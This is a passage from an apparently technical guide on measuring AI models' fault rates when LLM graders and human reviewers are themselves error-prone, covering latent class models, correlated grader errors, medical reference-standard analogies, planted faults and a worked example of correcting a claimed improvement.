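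A developer comparing two models can treat them as the two populations that the Hui–Walter method needs, but this assumes that the graders are equally accurate on both models, which is in doubt. Suppose the true fault rate falls from 30% to 20%, a reduction of a third. Two graders each have a false-alarm rate of 10% on both models, but their sensitivity is 80% on the old model and 70% on the new one. The method then estimates fault rates of 22.9% and 11.1%, a reduction of 51%, and a sensitivity of 90% for both graders. Because there are as many unknowns as independent frequencies, the fit is perfect and the output shows no sign of the error.

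### Solving for three graders

With three graders, a developer can analyse each model separately, which allows for graders being less accurate on one model than on the other. This analysis requires the graders' errors to be conditionally independent within each model's responses.

The calculation uses the covariance between each pair of graders, which is the share of responses both flag minus the share they would both flag if their verdicts were unrelated. If errors are conditionally independent, graders agree more often than chance only because they are responding to the same truth. Ameur and colleagues give the resulting equations, where c₁₂ is the covariance between graders 1 and 2:

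c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂, and likewise for the other pairs

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃

T is the third central moment. To calculate it, the developer subtracts each grader's flag rate from its verdict (1 for a flag, 0 for a pass), multiplies the three differences for each response, and averages the products. Squaring T and dividing by the product of the three covariances removes every J:

T²/(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)²/[θ(1 − θ)]

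If this ratio is r, then θ(1 − θ) = 1/(r + 4). Two fault rates satisfy this equation, one below 50% and one above, and the lower one is correct if T is positive.

If the fault rate θ is 20% and three graders have J of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the covariances c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃ are 0.0672, 0.056 and 0.048, and T is 0.02016. The ratio T²/(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) is 2.25, so θ(1 − θ) is 1/6.25, or 0.16, which gives θ = 0.2. The covariances then give each grader's J. For example, J₁² = c₁₂c₁₃/[θ(1 − θ)c₂₃] = 0.49, so J₁ = 0.7. These values and the flag rates give each grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

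The estimates would fit the verdicts equally well if "faulty" and "sound" were swapped, so the developer must also assume that each grader is better than chance.

Dawid and Skene published a more general fitting method in 1979, which works with any number of graders and with missing verdicts. It uses the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. The developer first gives each response a provisional probability of being faulty, such as the share of graders that flagged it. The developer then treats these probabilities as fractional labels to estimate the fault rate and each grader's error rates, and uses those estimates to recalculate the probabilities. The developer repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

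In the example, suppose all three graders have a false-alarm rate of 10%. A response that only graders 1 and 2 flag has an 86% chance of being faulty, while one that only grader 3 flags has a 10% chance. A majority vote would also classify the first as faulty and the second as not faulty, but it would count the weakest grader's vote as much as the strongest's.

### What shared errors do to the answer

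Earlier sections showed that language models share errors. Suppose graders 1 and 2 come from the same company and their errors are somewhat correlated, on both faulty and sound responses. This raises their covariance by 0.02, to 0.0872, and leaves T unchanged. The ratio falls to 1.73 and the estimated fault rate rises to 22.5%. The estimates of J become 0.76, 0.65 and 0.42, which overrate the two graders with shared errors and underrate the independent one.

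The bias can also go the other way. Each row below adds the same 0.02 to the covariance.

| Responses on which graders 1 and 2 share errors | Estimated fault rate (true rate 20%) |
|---|---|
| Faulty and sound | 22.5% |
| Sound only (shared false alarms) | 24.5% |
| Faulty only (shared missed faults) | 16.2% |

If the graders wrongly flagged the same responses from the old model and missed the same faults in the new model's responses, the developer would report that the fault rate fell by about a third, even though both models had the same rate. Training that removes noticeable faults but leaves subtle ones could shift the graders' errors in this direction.

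The same amount of shared error distorts the estimate more when faults are rare. If the true fault rate is 5% and the graders' accuracy is unchanged, adding 0.02 for both faulty and sound responses raises the estimate to 8.8%.

Graders that share no training data can also make dependent errors, because most of them miss the same subtle faults. Suppose three graders each catch 95% of obvious faults and 50% of subtle ones, like the earlier grader, and half the faults are subtle. With a false-alarm rate of 10% and a true fault rate of 20%, the method estimates a fault rate of 14.9% and a sensitivity of 87%, when the true sensitivity is 72.5%. It counts many responses with subtle faults as sound.

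### The medical criticism

Medical researchers have used latent class models for decades, and biostatisticians have repeatedly warned about them. The best-known warning is Albert and Dodd's *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004). According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, the paper showed that the models' estimates are sensitive to how dependence between tests is represented, and that it is nearly impossible to tell from the data which representation is right.

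Adding graders doesn't easily solve this. Four graders produce 15 independent frequencies for nine unknowns, which leaves room for six more. But each of the six pairs of graders can share errors on faulty responses, on sound ones or on both, which adds 12 unknowns. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of studies of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that the two forms of dependence researchers usually model are typically very difficult to distinguish with ten or fewer tests.

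Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas for the three-test case and concluded that the estimators "have no basis" when conditional independence fails. They advised against using the method in practice. The 2007 published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, instead calls for careful justification of any assumption about dependence, starting from a clear clinical definition of the disease.

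The definition matters because the method only divides cases into two groups that explain the pattern of agreement, without establishing that one of the groups has the disease. Likewise, it doesn't establish that a group of answers has the fault being measured. Valjakka and colleagues' faithfulness prompt led a grader to flag correct answers that contained details missing from the reference. Three graders using that prompt would probably agree closely, and the latent class would then be "answers with unsupported details" instead of "false answers". The estimated J could be high for all three even if they detected falsehoods poorly.

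Some researchers are more optimistic about assuming conditional independence. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* compares ways of detecting a genetic variant and reports no convincing evidence of correlated errors between them. Its researchers argue that the assumption is sometimes reasonable, though they accept that positively correlated errors would make the tests look too accurate. Their argument is plausible because laboratory methods can fail for unrelated physical reasons. An AI developer could get closer to this situation by combining, say, software tests, a human rater and a grader, but three language models with different prompts are much less likely to fail for unrelated reasons.

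### Proposed remedies

One response is to add terms to the model for dependence between errors. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* does this for four algorithms that look for pneumonia in hospital records. Its researchers first assumed independence, then allowed for correlated errors in selected pairs of algorithms. This is an improvement when there is good reason to expect correlated errors in those pairs and not in others. But Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that models with different dependence terms have given different sensitivities and specificities while each fitted the data well.

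The pneumonia study also used informative priors, meaning that the researchers chose probability distributions for the error rates before seeing the verdicts. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) applies the same idea to AI evaluation. Its model gives most judges a flat prior, which treats every sensitivity and specificity as equally likely, but gives human judges a prior that leans towards perfect accuracy. A prior can make an unidentified model produce a definite answer, but that answer depends on the prior no matter how many responses the graders label. In the two-grader example, a prior favouring sensitivities near 90% would give a fault rate near 15%, and one favouring 55% would give about 40%. Researchers who use priors should therefore report how much the result changes under other reasonable priors.

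The third remedy is to obtain reliable labels for some cases. According to the NIH summary, Albert and Dodd's follow-up work found that even a small percentage of such cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. This is the most convincing of the three remedies, although it gives up the method's main attraction, which is that it needs no reliable labels. If people can label a random sample of responses, the developer can also estimate the fault rate with the methods in the last section, which work regardless of how the graders' errors are related.

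### Tests on panels of language models

The three-grader method can give a wrong answer even when it fits the data exactly. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) reports verdicts from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 on 1,000 responses, of which experts judged 65% to be toxic. Solving the three-grader equations with the paper's published frequencies gives a toxic share of 51%, which is 14 percentage points too low, even though the solution matches every frequency and all its error rates are between 0 and 1.

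| Grader | J estimated without labels | J measured against the experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Claude-2 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The graders' errors coincided far more often than independent errors would. All three wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of non-toxic responses, compared with about 0.3% expected under independence, and all three missed the same 14% of toxic ones, compared with an expected 4.5%. These are old models, and newer ones may make fewer errors, but the errors that remain could still coincide.

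Chen and colleagues also prove that if graders' errors can depend on one another in any way, their verdicts alone are compatible with every fault rate from 0% to 100%. This is because any pattern of verdicts could come from graders that behave identically on faulty and sound responses, and such verdicts contain no information about the truth. Assuming that graders flag faulty responses at least as often as sound ones doesn't help, because identical behaviour satisfies that assumption too.

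What does help is outside evidence on how accurate the graders are. If a grader's sensitivity is at least s_min and its false-alarm rate is at most f_max, then:

(p − f_max)/(1 − f_max) ≤ θ ≤ p/s_min

GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses. The expert labels supported a sensitivity of at least 75.5% and a false-alarm rate of at most 17.7%, so the toxic share was between 46.8% and 74.4%. The range is wide, but it contains the experts' 65%, which the three-grader estimate missed by 14 points. When Chen and colleagues used only the number of graders that flagged each response, the range widened to 31–79%. Developers should therefore store each grader's verdict, not just the vote count.

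Asking one grader the same question many times is cheaper than asking several graders, but less useful. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open-weight models, which judged each of 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts. On the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten repeated verdicts gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

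A latent class model that assumed independence gave overconfident results on these verdicts. It overstated J in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, with a median error of 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers the grader accepted never contained the value calculated from human labels. When a grader gives the same verdict ten times, the independence assumption implies a very low error rate, although the grader may be repeating the same mistake.

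Zhang and Martinez then added a term for the correlation between verdicts on the same answer, which requires at least five verdicts per answer. On the balanced data, the new intervals contained the human-label value in 19 of 21 cases. But they were 53 percentage points wide on average, too wide to be of much use in estimating how often the grader missed a fault. In simulations with very high correlation, the new model still overestimated J by 0.19, compared with 0.22 for the old one.

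Results also depended on how good the grader was. The estimated share of correct answers was off by an average of 2.7 points when J was above 0.8 and 33.5 points when J was below 0.2, so the method worked best where correction was least needed. Where J was positive, revealing the human labels for 10% of the answers cut the average error from 12.2 points to 2.7. This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the labelled answers to contain about the same share of correct ones as the whole sample. The labels also didn't improve the model's verdicts on the remaining answers.

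Ameur and colleagues tested the three-grader method in simulations where they controlled the dependence among the graders. As the dependence grew, the average error in the estimated success rate rose from 0.85 to 3.43 percentage points, which is larger than many reported gains. Human audits of a random 10% of the trajectories kept the error below one point. The strongest dependence they simulated was 0.231, but an earlier analysis they cite found 0.41 to 0.70 among real web-agent graders. If the two figures use the same measure, the method would probably do worse in practice.

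### Modelling the shared bias

Another approach tries to estimate the shared errors and remove them. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that hidden factors drive the graders' scores, namely the quality of the response and one or more confounders such as length or style. Their method separates direct links between particular graders from factors that affect many graders at once, then weights the graders according to the quality factor. They tested two versions with 11 to 20 small language models as graders. The table gives the percentage of items on which each method matched the reference label.

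| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-SAFER (safer response) | 69.8 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP (preferred response) | 62.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize (preferred summary) | 60.0 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

Dawid–Skene did worse than a simple majority vote on three of the six datasets of this type, including two in the table. If several graders share a bias, the method can treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy and give them more weight.

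CARE often did better, but the best version varied. On SHP, one version scored 15 points higher than the other, and the weaker one scored below majority vote. A developer without labels would not know which to choose. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to majority vote on one dataset of numerical ratings. Compared with averaging the graders' scores on that dataset, the reduction was about 9%.

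The harder problem is deciding which hidden factor is quality. By default, CARE-SVD picks the factor that explains the most shared variation. This works if graders respond more strongly to quality than to anything else, but it fails if their main shared preference is for long answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated responses when the default is in doubt. They measured CARE's accuracy on individual items, not whether it recovers the fault rate, so their results don't support using it to correct a published percentage.

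### Statistics that describe the test set

Some developers judge a grader by the internal consistency of its verdicts, which also requires no labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested one measure of this consistency, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient. It is high when responses that satisfy one item on a checklist also tend to satisfy the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 180 short answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. The coefficient for its verdicts was 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 that a perfect grader would have received.

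In simulations, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 at the same error rate, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A higher coefficient for a new model's responses could therefore mean that those responses vary more in quality, with no change in the grader's accuracy.

### What a panel can still do

When two graders give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the share of responses on which they disagree. This holds whether or not their errors are independent. GPT-4 and Claude-2 disagreed on 39% of the toxicity examples, but their actual error rates added up to 65% because both were sometimes wrong about the same response. Frequent disagreement therefore shows that many labels are wrong, but graders who rarely disagree may still be making the same mistakes.

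Panels can also help choose which items people should check. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, rank items by the risk that a panel's majority vote is wrong. Their score combines the graders' uncertainty, how far each grader's confidence differs from what the others' verdicts predict, and, where available, how much the verdicts change when the wording or order of the answers changes. On HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, the majority vote of six graders was wrong on 19% of all items and 8% of the half with the lowest risk scores, but a simpler baseline did almost as well.

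Low-risk items still need some checks. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, the majority vote was wrong on 24% of the items in the lowest-risk half. The risk score is worst at finding errors that every grader makes with confidence. A developer can therefore use it to set each response's chance of getting a human label in an AIPW audit, as long as no response's chance is zero.

When no audit is possible, the developer can use a panel for a sensitivity analysis, calculating the fault rate first under independence and then with increasing amounts of dependence. In one simulated example from Ameur and colleagues, the true success rate was 52.5% and the estimate under independence was 50.2%. Allowing for the full amount of dependence in the simulation gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%, and allowing for half of it gave 45.7% to 54.7%. The developer cannot infer from the verdicts how much dependence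 to allow, so that limit has to come from human labels, separate experiments or a range chosen in advance. If no limit can be justified, Ameur and colleagues recommend publishing the whole set of results and not ranking the models.

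## What to do when the human labels are wrong too

Corrections that use human labels, such as the one Lee and colleagues recommend, estimate the rate at which the human labelers would find faults. This is the true fault rate only if the labelers are right.

Suppose 500 of a model's 10,000 responses are faulty, and the people checking them miss 30% of faults but raise no false alarms. They would find 350 faults, a rate of 3.5% instead of 5%. A grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 875 responses. If its misses are unrelated to theirs, people confirm 280 of those flags and reject 595, although 120 of the rejected flags are real faults. Measured against the human labels, the grader's sensitivity is still 80% but its false-alarm rate is 595/9,650, or 6.17%. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives:

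(8.75% − 6.17%)/(80% − 6.17%) = 3.5%

PPI++ gives 3.5% too. Labelling more responses only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

If people miss the same share of each model's faults, the measured gain in percentage points shrinks but the relative reduction stays correct, as with a grader. If they miss different shares, both figures are distorted. For example, if the true fault rate falls from 10% to 5%, and people miss 30% of the old model's faults but 45% of the new model's, perhaps because training has made those faults more persuasive, they report a drop from 7% to 2.75%. That is a 61% reduction, when the true reduction is 50%.

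Human checkers do miss errors on this scale. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, re-examined summaries that people had already compared with their source texts. They had a language model suggest as many possible errors as it could, then judged each suggestion themselves. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had passed, 128 contained errors. Across the whole dataset, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so the original annotators had missed about a quarter of the errors now known. The new total still leaves out any errors that neither the model nor the people found.

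### Missed faults and real disagreements

Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators labelled answers from 17 models and reached a kappa of at least 0.94 for every model. Both worked from the same verified answers, so a mistake in those answers would have misled them both without lowering the kappa.

Low agreement is harder to interpret. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) had two people mark the errors in a set of summaries. One marked 176 errors and the other 154, but the passages they marked barely overlapped, with an F1 score of 0.20 under strict matching and 0.34 under lenient matching. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and 1 is a perfect match.) Each person may have found errors that the other missed, or they may have had different ideas of what counts as an error, or of where one begins and ends.

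A developer can often tell a rater's mistake from a disagreement over definitions by showing each rater the other's evidence. A rater who missed a wrong date will usually accept the correction. Two raters who have seen the same evidence and still disagree about whether an answer is evasive probably define "evasive" differently, in which case more careful checking won't produce a single right answer.

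For contested questions, the developer has to decide what the evaluation should estimate. One choice is the fault rate under a written rule fixed in advance, which suits a policy the model is supposed to follow. Another is the average share of qualified raters who would call a response faulty. This requires sampling raters as well as responses, because two raters may not represent the rest.

When raters disagree, a majority vote can greatly exaggerate the change between two models. Suppose raters disagree about 100 responses from each model, with 60% flagging each of the old model's responses as faulty and 45% flagging each of the new model's. With enough raters, a majority vote counts 100 faults for the old model and none for the new one, while the average rater's count falls only from 60 to 45. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction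 Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, describe a related problem in medicine, where forcing experts to call each patient diseased or healthy can bias the estimated accuracy of a test.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues dropped 181 examples because they could not decide whether a suggested error was real. That is reasonable for a benchmark that needs clear answers, but discarding difficult cases would bias a fault rate. A developer could report a range instead. Of the 500 summaries that the original annotators had passed, 88 were undecidable, so the share with errors was between 26% and 43%, depending on how many of the 88 had errors.

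### Expert panels

When no single test settles a diagnosis, medical researchers often ask a panel of experts to decide from all the available information. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that did this. Nearly half of the studies that reported the panel's size used only two people, and 83% of all the studies left out key details of the method.

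How a panel reaches its verdict matters as much as its size. Suppose three raters each catch 70% of faults, and their misses are independent. At least one of them notices 97% of the faults, but a majority vote catches only 78%. If a rater who notices a fault can show it to the other two, discussion may recover most of the difference, though it can't recover faults that all three miss. Discussion also lets a confident member sway the others, and Bertens and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether group decisions are better than individual ones. Having each rater record a verdict before the discussion preserves the individual verdicts as well as the group's.

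Panels must also decide whether to look at the result of the test under study. Seeing it risks incorporation bias, but hiding it may deprive them of useful evidence. Two of the 81 studies asked the panel for a diagnosis without the result and then again with it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used a similar approach for text labels, showing annotators the model's output only after they had made their first judgements. The model found some examples that people had overlooked. A developer estimating a fault rate should keep both sets of verdicts, because the difference between them shows how much the grader influenced the final labels.

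### Composite references

Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, proposed the composite reference, which combines other tests by a fixed rule, as an alternative to discrepant analysis. In their example, a chlamydia study of 324 people, the new test detected 20 of the 23 infections found by cell culture, a sensitivity of 87.0%. Discrepant analysis, which used a genetic test to settle only the disagreements between the new test and culture, raised the estimate to 92.3%.

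Alonzo and Pepe instead counted a patient as infected if either the culture or the genetic test was positive, which meant running the genetic test on everyone with a negative culture. The genetic test found two infections that the culture and the new test had both missed, and the new test's sensitivity was 82.8%. If it had found nine, the sensitivity would have been 66.7%. Because testing all the negatives is expensive, they suggest testing a random sample and weighting the results.

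Later researchers criticised the "any positive" rule. *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) showed that each added test makes the composite more sensitive but less specific, unless every test has perfect specificity. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) adds that the results depend on how common the disease is, so they may not be comparable across studies.

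That second criticism matters when a developer compares models with different fault rates. Suppose the true fault rate falls from 5% in one model to 2.5% in another. Three raters each catch 70% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound responses, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for calling a response faulty | Old model | New model | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater flags it | 8.3% | 6.6% | 20% |
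| Any of three raters flags it | 18.4% | 16.3% | 11% |
| At least two of three flag it | 4.6% | 2.7% | 42% |

The two-of-three rule does best here, but it loses much of its advantage if the raters make the same mistakes. An "any positive" rule is safer when each check almost never flags a sound response. For example, a developer could count a response as faulty if it cites a court case that doesn't exist or contains code that won't run.

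Adding a weaker check to the reference can also make the estimate less accurate. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. Its apparent sensitivity is also 80% when measured against a reference that misses half of all infections but raises no false alarms. It falls to 52.5% when measured against a composite of that reference and a second, less specific test. If the new test's errors are strongly correlated with the second test's, the figure rises to 75.4%, which is close to the true value only because two biases offset each other.

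### A fair umpire

Comparing a new test with the reference can't show that the new test is better, because any correct result missing from the reference counts as an error. *Conceptual, Regulatory and Strategic Imperatives* makes this point about brain-wave tests validated against doctors' impressions. The same problem arises when a grader finds real errors that human raters miss, as OpenAI concluded its GPT-5 grader did.

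In *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008) suggest asking which test leads to better decisions instead of trying to measure accuracy. Only the cases where the tests disagree matter for this, because the decision is the same when they agree. They suggest using a third test, the "fair umpire", to judge the disagreements. It can be imperfect, but it must distinguish diseased from healthy patients to some degree and must not favour either test. The umpire may be a later outcome, such as how the illness progresses or whether treatment works.

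In the example at the start of this section, the grader and the people disagree on 665 responses. The people are right on 545 of them and the grader on 120. An umpire that catches 70% of faults, wrongly flags 10% of sound responses and makes independent errors would agree with the people about 512 times and the grader 153 times, so it would correctly favor the people overall despite its many mistakes. If the umpire were another language model that repeated half of the grader's false alarms, it would agree with the grader 343 times and the people 322 times, and the grader would wrongly appear more accurate.

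The labeller that is right more often isn't always more useful. Among the disputed responses, the grader finds 120 faults that people missed and misses 70 that people found. Using the grader instead of people catches 50 more faults but adds 475 false alarms. The grader is the better choice if missing a fault is more than 9.5 times as bad as raising a false alarm, which may be true for deception but probably isn't for a misspelt name.

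Like discrepant analysis, this method can't measure sensitivity or the fault rate, because the umpire never sees the 30 faults that both labellers missed.

An umpire should also not know which side gave which verdict. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a third annotator received ten replies on which a person and an automated grader had disagreed, mixed with ten on which two people had agreed, with nothing to mark which were which. The umpire also needs to be able to reject both answers. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 disputed labels and found that most of the disagreements were the model's errors, but many were mistakes by the original annotators, and in a few cases both were wrong.

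Doctors sometimes use a patient's later progress to check a diagnosis. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Diagnostic Scoring Systems for Childhood Tuberculosis* notes that the reference for childhood tuberculosis may include the response to treatment, which doctors can judge only after at least two months. A rough equivalent in software is whether maintainers fix a reported flaw. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites a report by the maintainer of *curl*, a widely used data-transfer tool, that the project had fixed more than 100 issues raised by AI tools. A fix is better evidence of a real flaw than a rater's opinion, because maintainers have to put work into it. But this kind of follow-up provides little information about flaws that nobody reported.

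### Documents, code and proofs

Raters can judge a claim more reliably against a document than from memory, but an automated comparison still needs checks on both the claims it flags and the claims it accepts. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) compares medical answers with published guidelines. Experts audited the claims that the verifier flagged and separately checked accepted claims for errors. The second check oversampled claims that another automated judge disputed, so pooling the results without correcting for this would have overstated the miss rate about threefold. The study also counts "phantom refutations", correct claims that the system rejected and rewrote.

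Other pipelines recheck only one kind of verdict. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) has GPT-5.4 compare claims with a source paper, then gives those marked as contradicted to a coding agent that can read the paper's code, figures and tables. The agent can remove false alarms but can't find contradictions that GPT-5.4 missed. A claim may also be true but not covered by the source. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that language models tend to label such claims as supported because they match what the models learned in training.

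Running the code can fairly settle a disagreement between the model and the human label if neither the model nor the labeler wrote the tests. Passing the tests is weaker evidence than failing them. *Vibe Coding* reports that AI-written tests often compile and pass but are worse than human-written ones at detecting faults. If the model being evaluated writes its own tests, the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both the code and the tests.

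Reading the code can reveal faults that a reviewer who reads only the paper would miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several praised the AI for finding problems in the analysis code, and one said a human reviewer would not have opened it. One expert used Claude Code to check points raised by GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, but Claude Code may share Claude 4.5's errors.

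A proof checker can very reliably verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original question. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) re-examined two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic, and found errors in 42.5% and 42% of the examples. Correcting them changed models' measured performance by up to 23 points. Once a proof has passed the checker, people should therefore focus on checking the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

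### Planting known faults

Laboratories can measure a test's sensitivity by adding the target to clean samples and counting how many of those samples the test detects. According to *Detecting Leishmania in dogs*, using such "spiked samples" assumes that the spiking worked and that none of the target got into the other samples. A developer can likewise insert known faults into sound responses and mix these responses with the ordinary ones that people check.

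If people find 70 of 100 planted faults, their estimated sensitivity is 70%. If they also find faults in 3.5% of natural responses, dividing by 0.70 gives a corrected fault rate of 5%. Sampling error in the 70% alone means the corrected rate could be from about 4.5% to 5.8%. Detecting a difference between 70% sensitivity on one model and 55% on another would take about 160 planted faults per model.

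The calculation assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones, and recent measurements suggest that they are often easier.

| Study and checker | Planted faults | Natural or model-generated faults |
|---|---|---|
| *DetailVerifyBench*, Gemini 3 Pro (F1) | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| *DetailVerifyBench*, GPT-5.4 (F1) | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 (detection rate) | 0.85 | 0.66 |

*DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests whether models can locate errors in long image captions. It attributes the gap between results on planted and real errors to planted errors being isolated changes to clean text. The model that did better on planted errors also did better on real ones, so planting errors may be more useful for ranking checkers than for measuring their sensitivity. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests checkers of academic citations, false citations written by language models were harder to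 detect than altered versions of real citations.

These figures are for models, and the gap for people may differ. If it were as large as GPT-5.1's, people who caught 70% of natural faults would catch about 90% of planted ones. The corrected fault rate would then be 3.9%, which is closer to the true rate than the uncorrected 3.5% but still too low. So when planted faults are easier to catch and people raise no false alarms, the corrected rate is a minimum for the true rate.

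Natural faults are also messier. *OptArgus* (2026), which looks for errors in mathematical models written by AI, reports that one example may contain several interacting mistakes, some caused by others. People who invent faults by imitating their own slips may produce the wrong kinds. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) checked 620 hallucinated answers for typical human slips, such as choosing the wrong Japanese character or the wrong unit, and found only one answer that contained any.

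Natural faults can be too rare to collect, which is one reason *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives for planting them. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, planted false claims in peer reviews of scientific papers. They used a language model to discard edits that left the meaning unchanged, and kept only base reviews that fitted the overall assessment of the paper. Experts found only 20 natural examples in 1,161 real reviews. A detector trained only on planted faults caught all 20, but its false-alarm rate was 22.1%. If that rate applies to the other 1,141 reviews, about 93% of its flags were false. With only 20 cases, its sensitivity to the kinds of fault that experts notice could be as low as about 83%.

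*Mycelium* (2026) describes a compromise that it calls semi-natural data, in which researchers create conditions that make a model err on its own. One benchmark, for example, withholds the documents needed to answer a question. The mix of errors may differ from that in ordinary use. A developer comparing two models could collect errors from each this way, confirm them against the withheld documents, and test how many the usual raters find.

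### More time and better tools

Giving raters more time or help is the simplest remedy for missed faults, but its effect needs measuring. The re-examination by Peisakhovsky and colleagues shows that a model's suggestions can help experts find many more errors. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, the best assisted procedures brought label accuracy to 90% after people reviewed 20% of one dataset and 5% of the other. This greatly reduces the amount of reviewing, but a reference with 10% of its labels wrong is still too inaccurate to measure a fault rate of 5%.

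Tools that help raters can also direct their attention to the wrong faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-generated code reviews found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, and saved no time. Anyone who gives raters a new tool should therefore plant both serious and minor faults and compare how many of each the raters find with and without it. Raters should also use the same tools and spend the same time per response for both the old and new models. If they check only the new model's responses more thoroughly, they will find more of its faults and the improvement will look smaller than it is.

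## Reporting a corrected gain, with a full worked example

Suppose a developer tests its old and new models on 10,000 prompts each, drawn at random from ordinary use. The same grader labels every response and flags 12% of the old model's and 6% of the new model's. Before deciding whether to announce that the new model "makes false statements half as often", the developer asks people to check some of each model's responses.

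### From flags to fault rates

For each model, reviewers receive 200 randomly chosen flagged responses and 400 randomly chosen passed ones. The developer mixes these together and hides both the grader's verdict and the model's name.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses | 1,200 | 600 |
| Faulty among the 200 checked | 150 (75%) | 130 (65%) |
| Passed responses | 8,800 | 9,400 |
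| Faulty among the 400 checked | 8 (2%) | 16 (4%) |
| Estimated faults that the grader caught | 900 | 390 |
| Estimated faults that the grader missed | 176 | 376 |
| Estimated fault rate | 10.8% | 7.7% |

The estimated number of faults is each group's faulty share multiplied by the group's size, summed over the groups. For the old model, 75% of 1,200 is 900 and 2% of 8,800 is 176, for a total of 1,076 faults in 10,000 responses. The estimated fault rate fell by 3.1 percentage points, a relative drop of 29%.

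The variance of each fault rate is:

p²a(1 − a)/200 + (1 − p)²b(1 − b)/400 + p(1 − p)(a − b)²/10,000

Here p is the flag rate, a is the faulty share of the checked flagged responses, and b is the faulty share of the checked passed ones. The first two terms are uncertainty from the human check, and the third is uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The standard errors are 0.76 points for the old model and 0.95 for the new one, which gives 1.2 for the difference. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.7 to 5.5 points. The interval for the relative reduction, calculated on a log scale, is about 6% to 46%. The new model is probably better, but the relative reduction is probably smaller than the 50% in the draft announcement.

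More than four-fifths of the variance comes from the passed responses, where reviewers found only 24 faults. Another 400 labels on the new model's passed responses would reduce the margin of error from 2.4 points to 2.0, while 400 more on flagged responses would reduce it only to 2.3.

### What happened to the grader

The grader caught 900 of the old model's 1,076 faults, a sensitivity of 84%, but only 390 of the new model's 766, or 51%. The 95% intervals are roughly 72–91% and 39–63%, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The grader's false-alarm rate also fell, from 3.4% to 2.3%. By the earlier formula, 2.5 points of the six-point fall in the flag rate come from the real improvement, 2.5 from the drop in sensitivity and 1.0 from the drop in the false-alarm rate.

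The developer could easily have overlooked this. In the reviewers' unweighted results, the grader appears to have caught 150 of 158 faults for the old model (95%) and 130 of 146 for the new one (89%), which looks good for both.

Pooling the two audits would also have hidden the change. The pooled data give a single sensitivity of 70% and false-alarm rate of 2.8%. Correcting both models' flag rates with these values gives a worse answer than not correcting them.

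| Method | Old model | New model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flags | 12.0% | 6.0% | 50% |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 13.7% | 4.7% | 65% |
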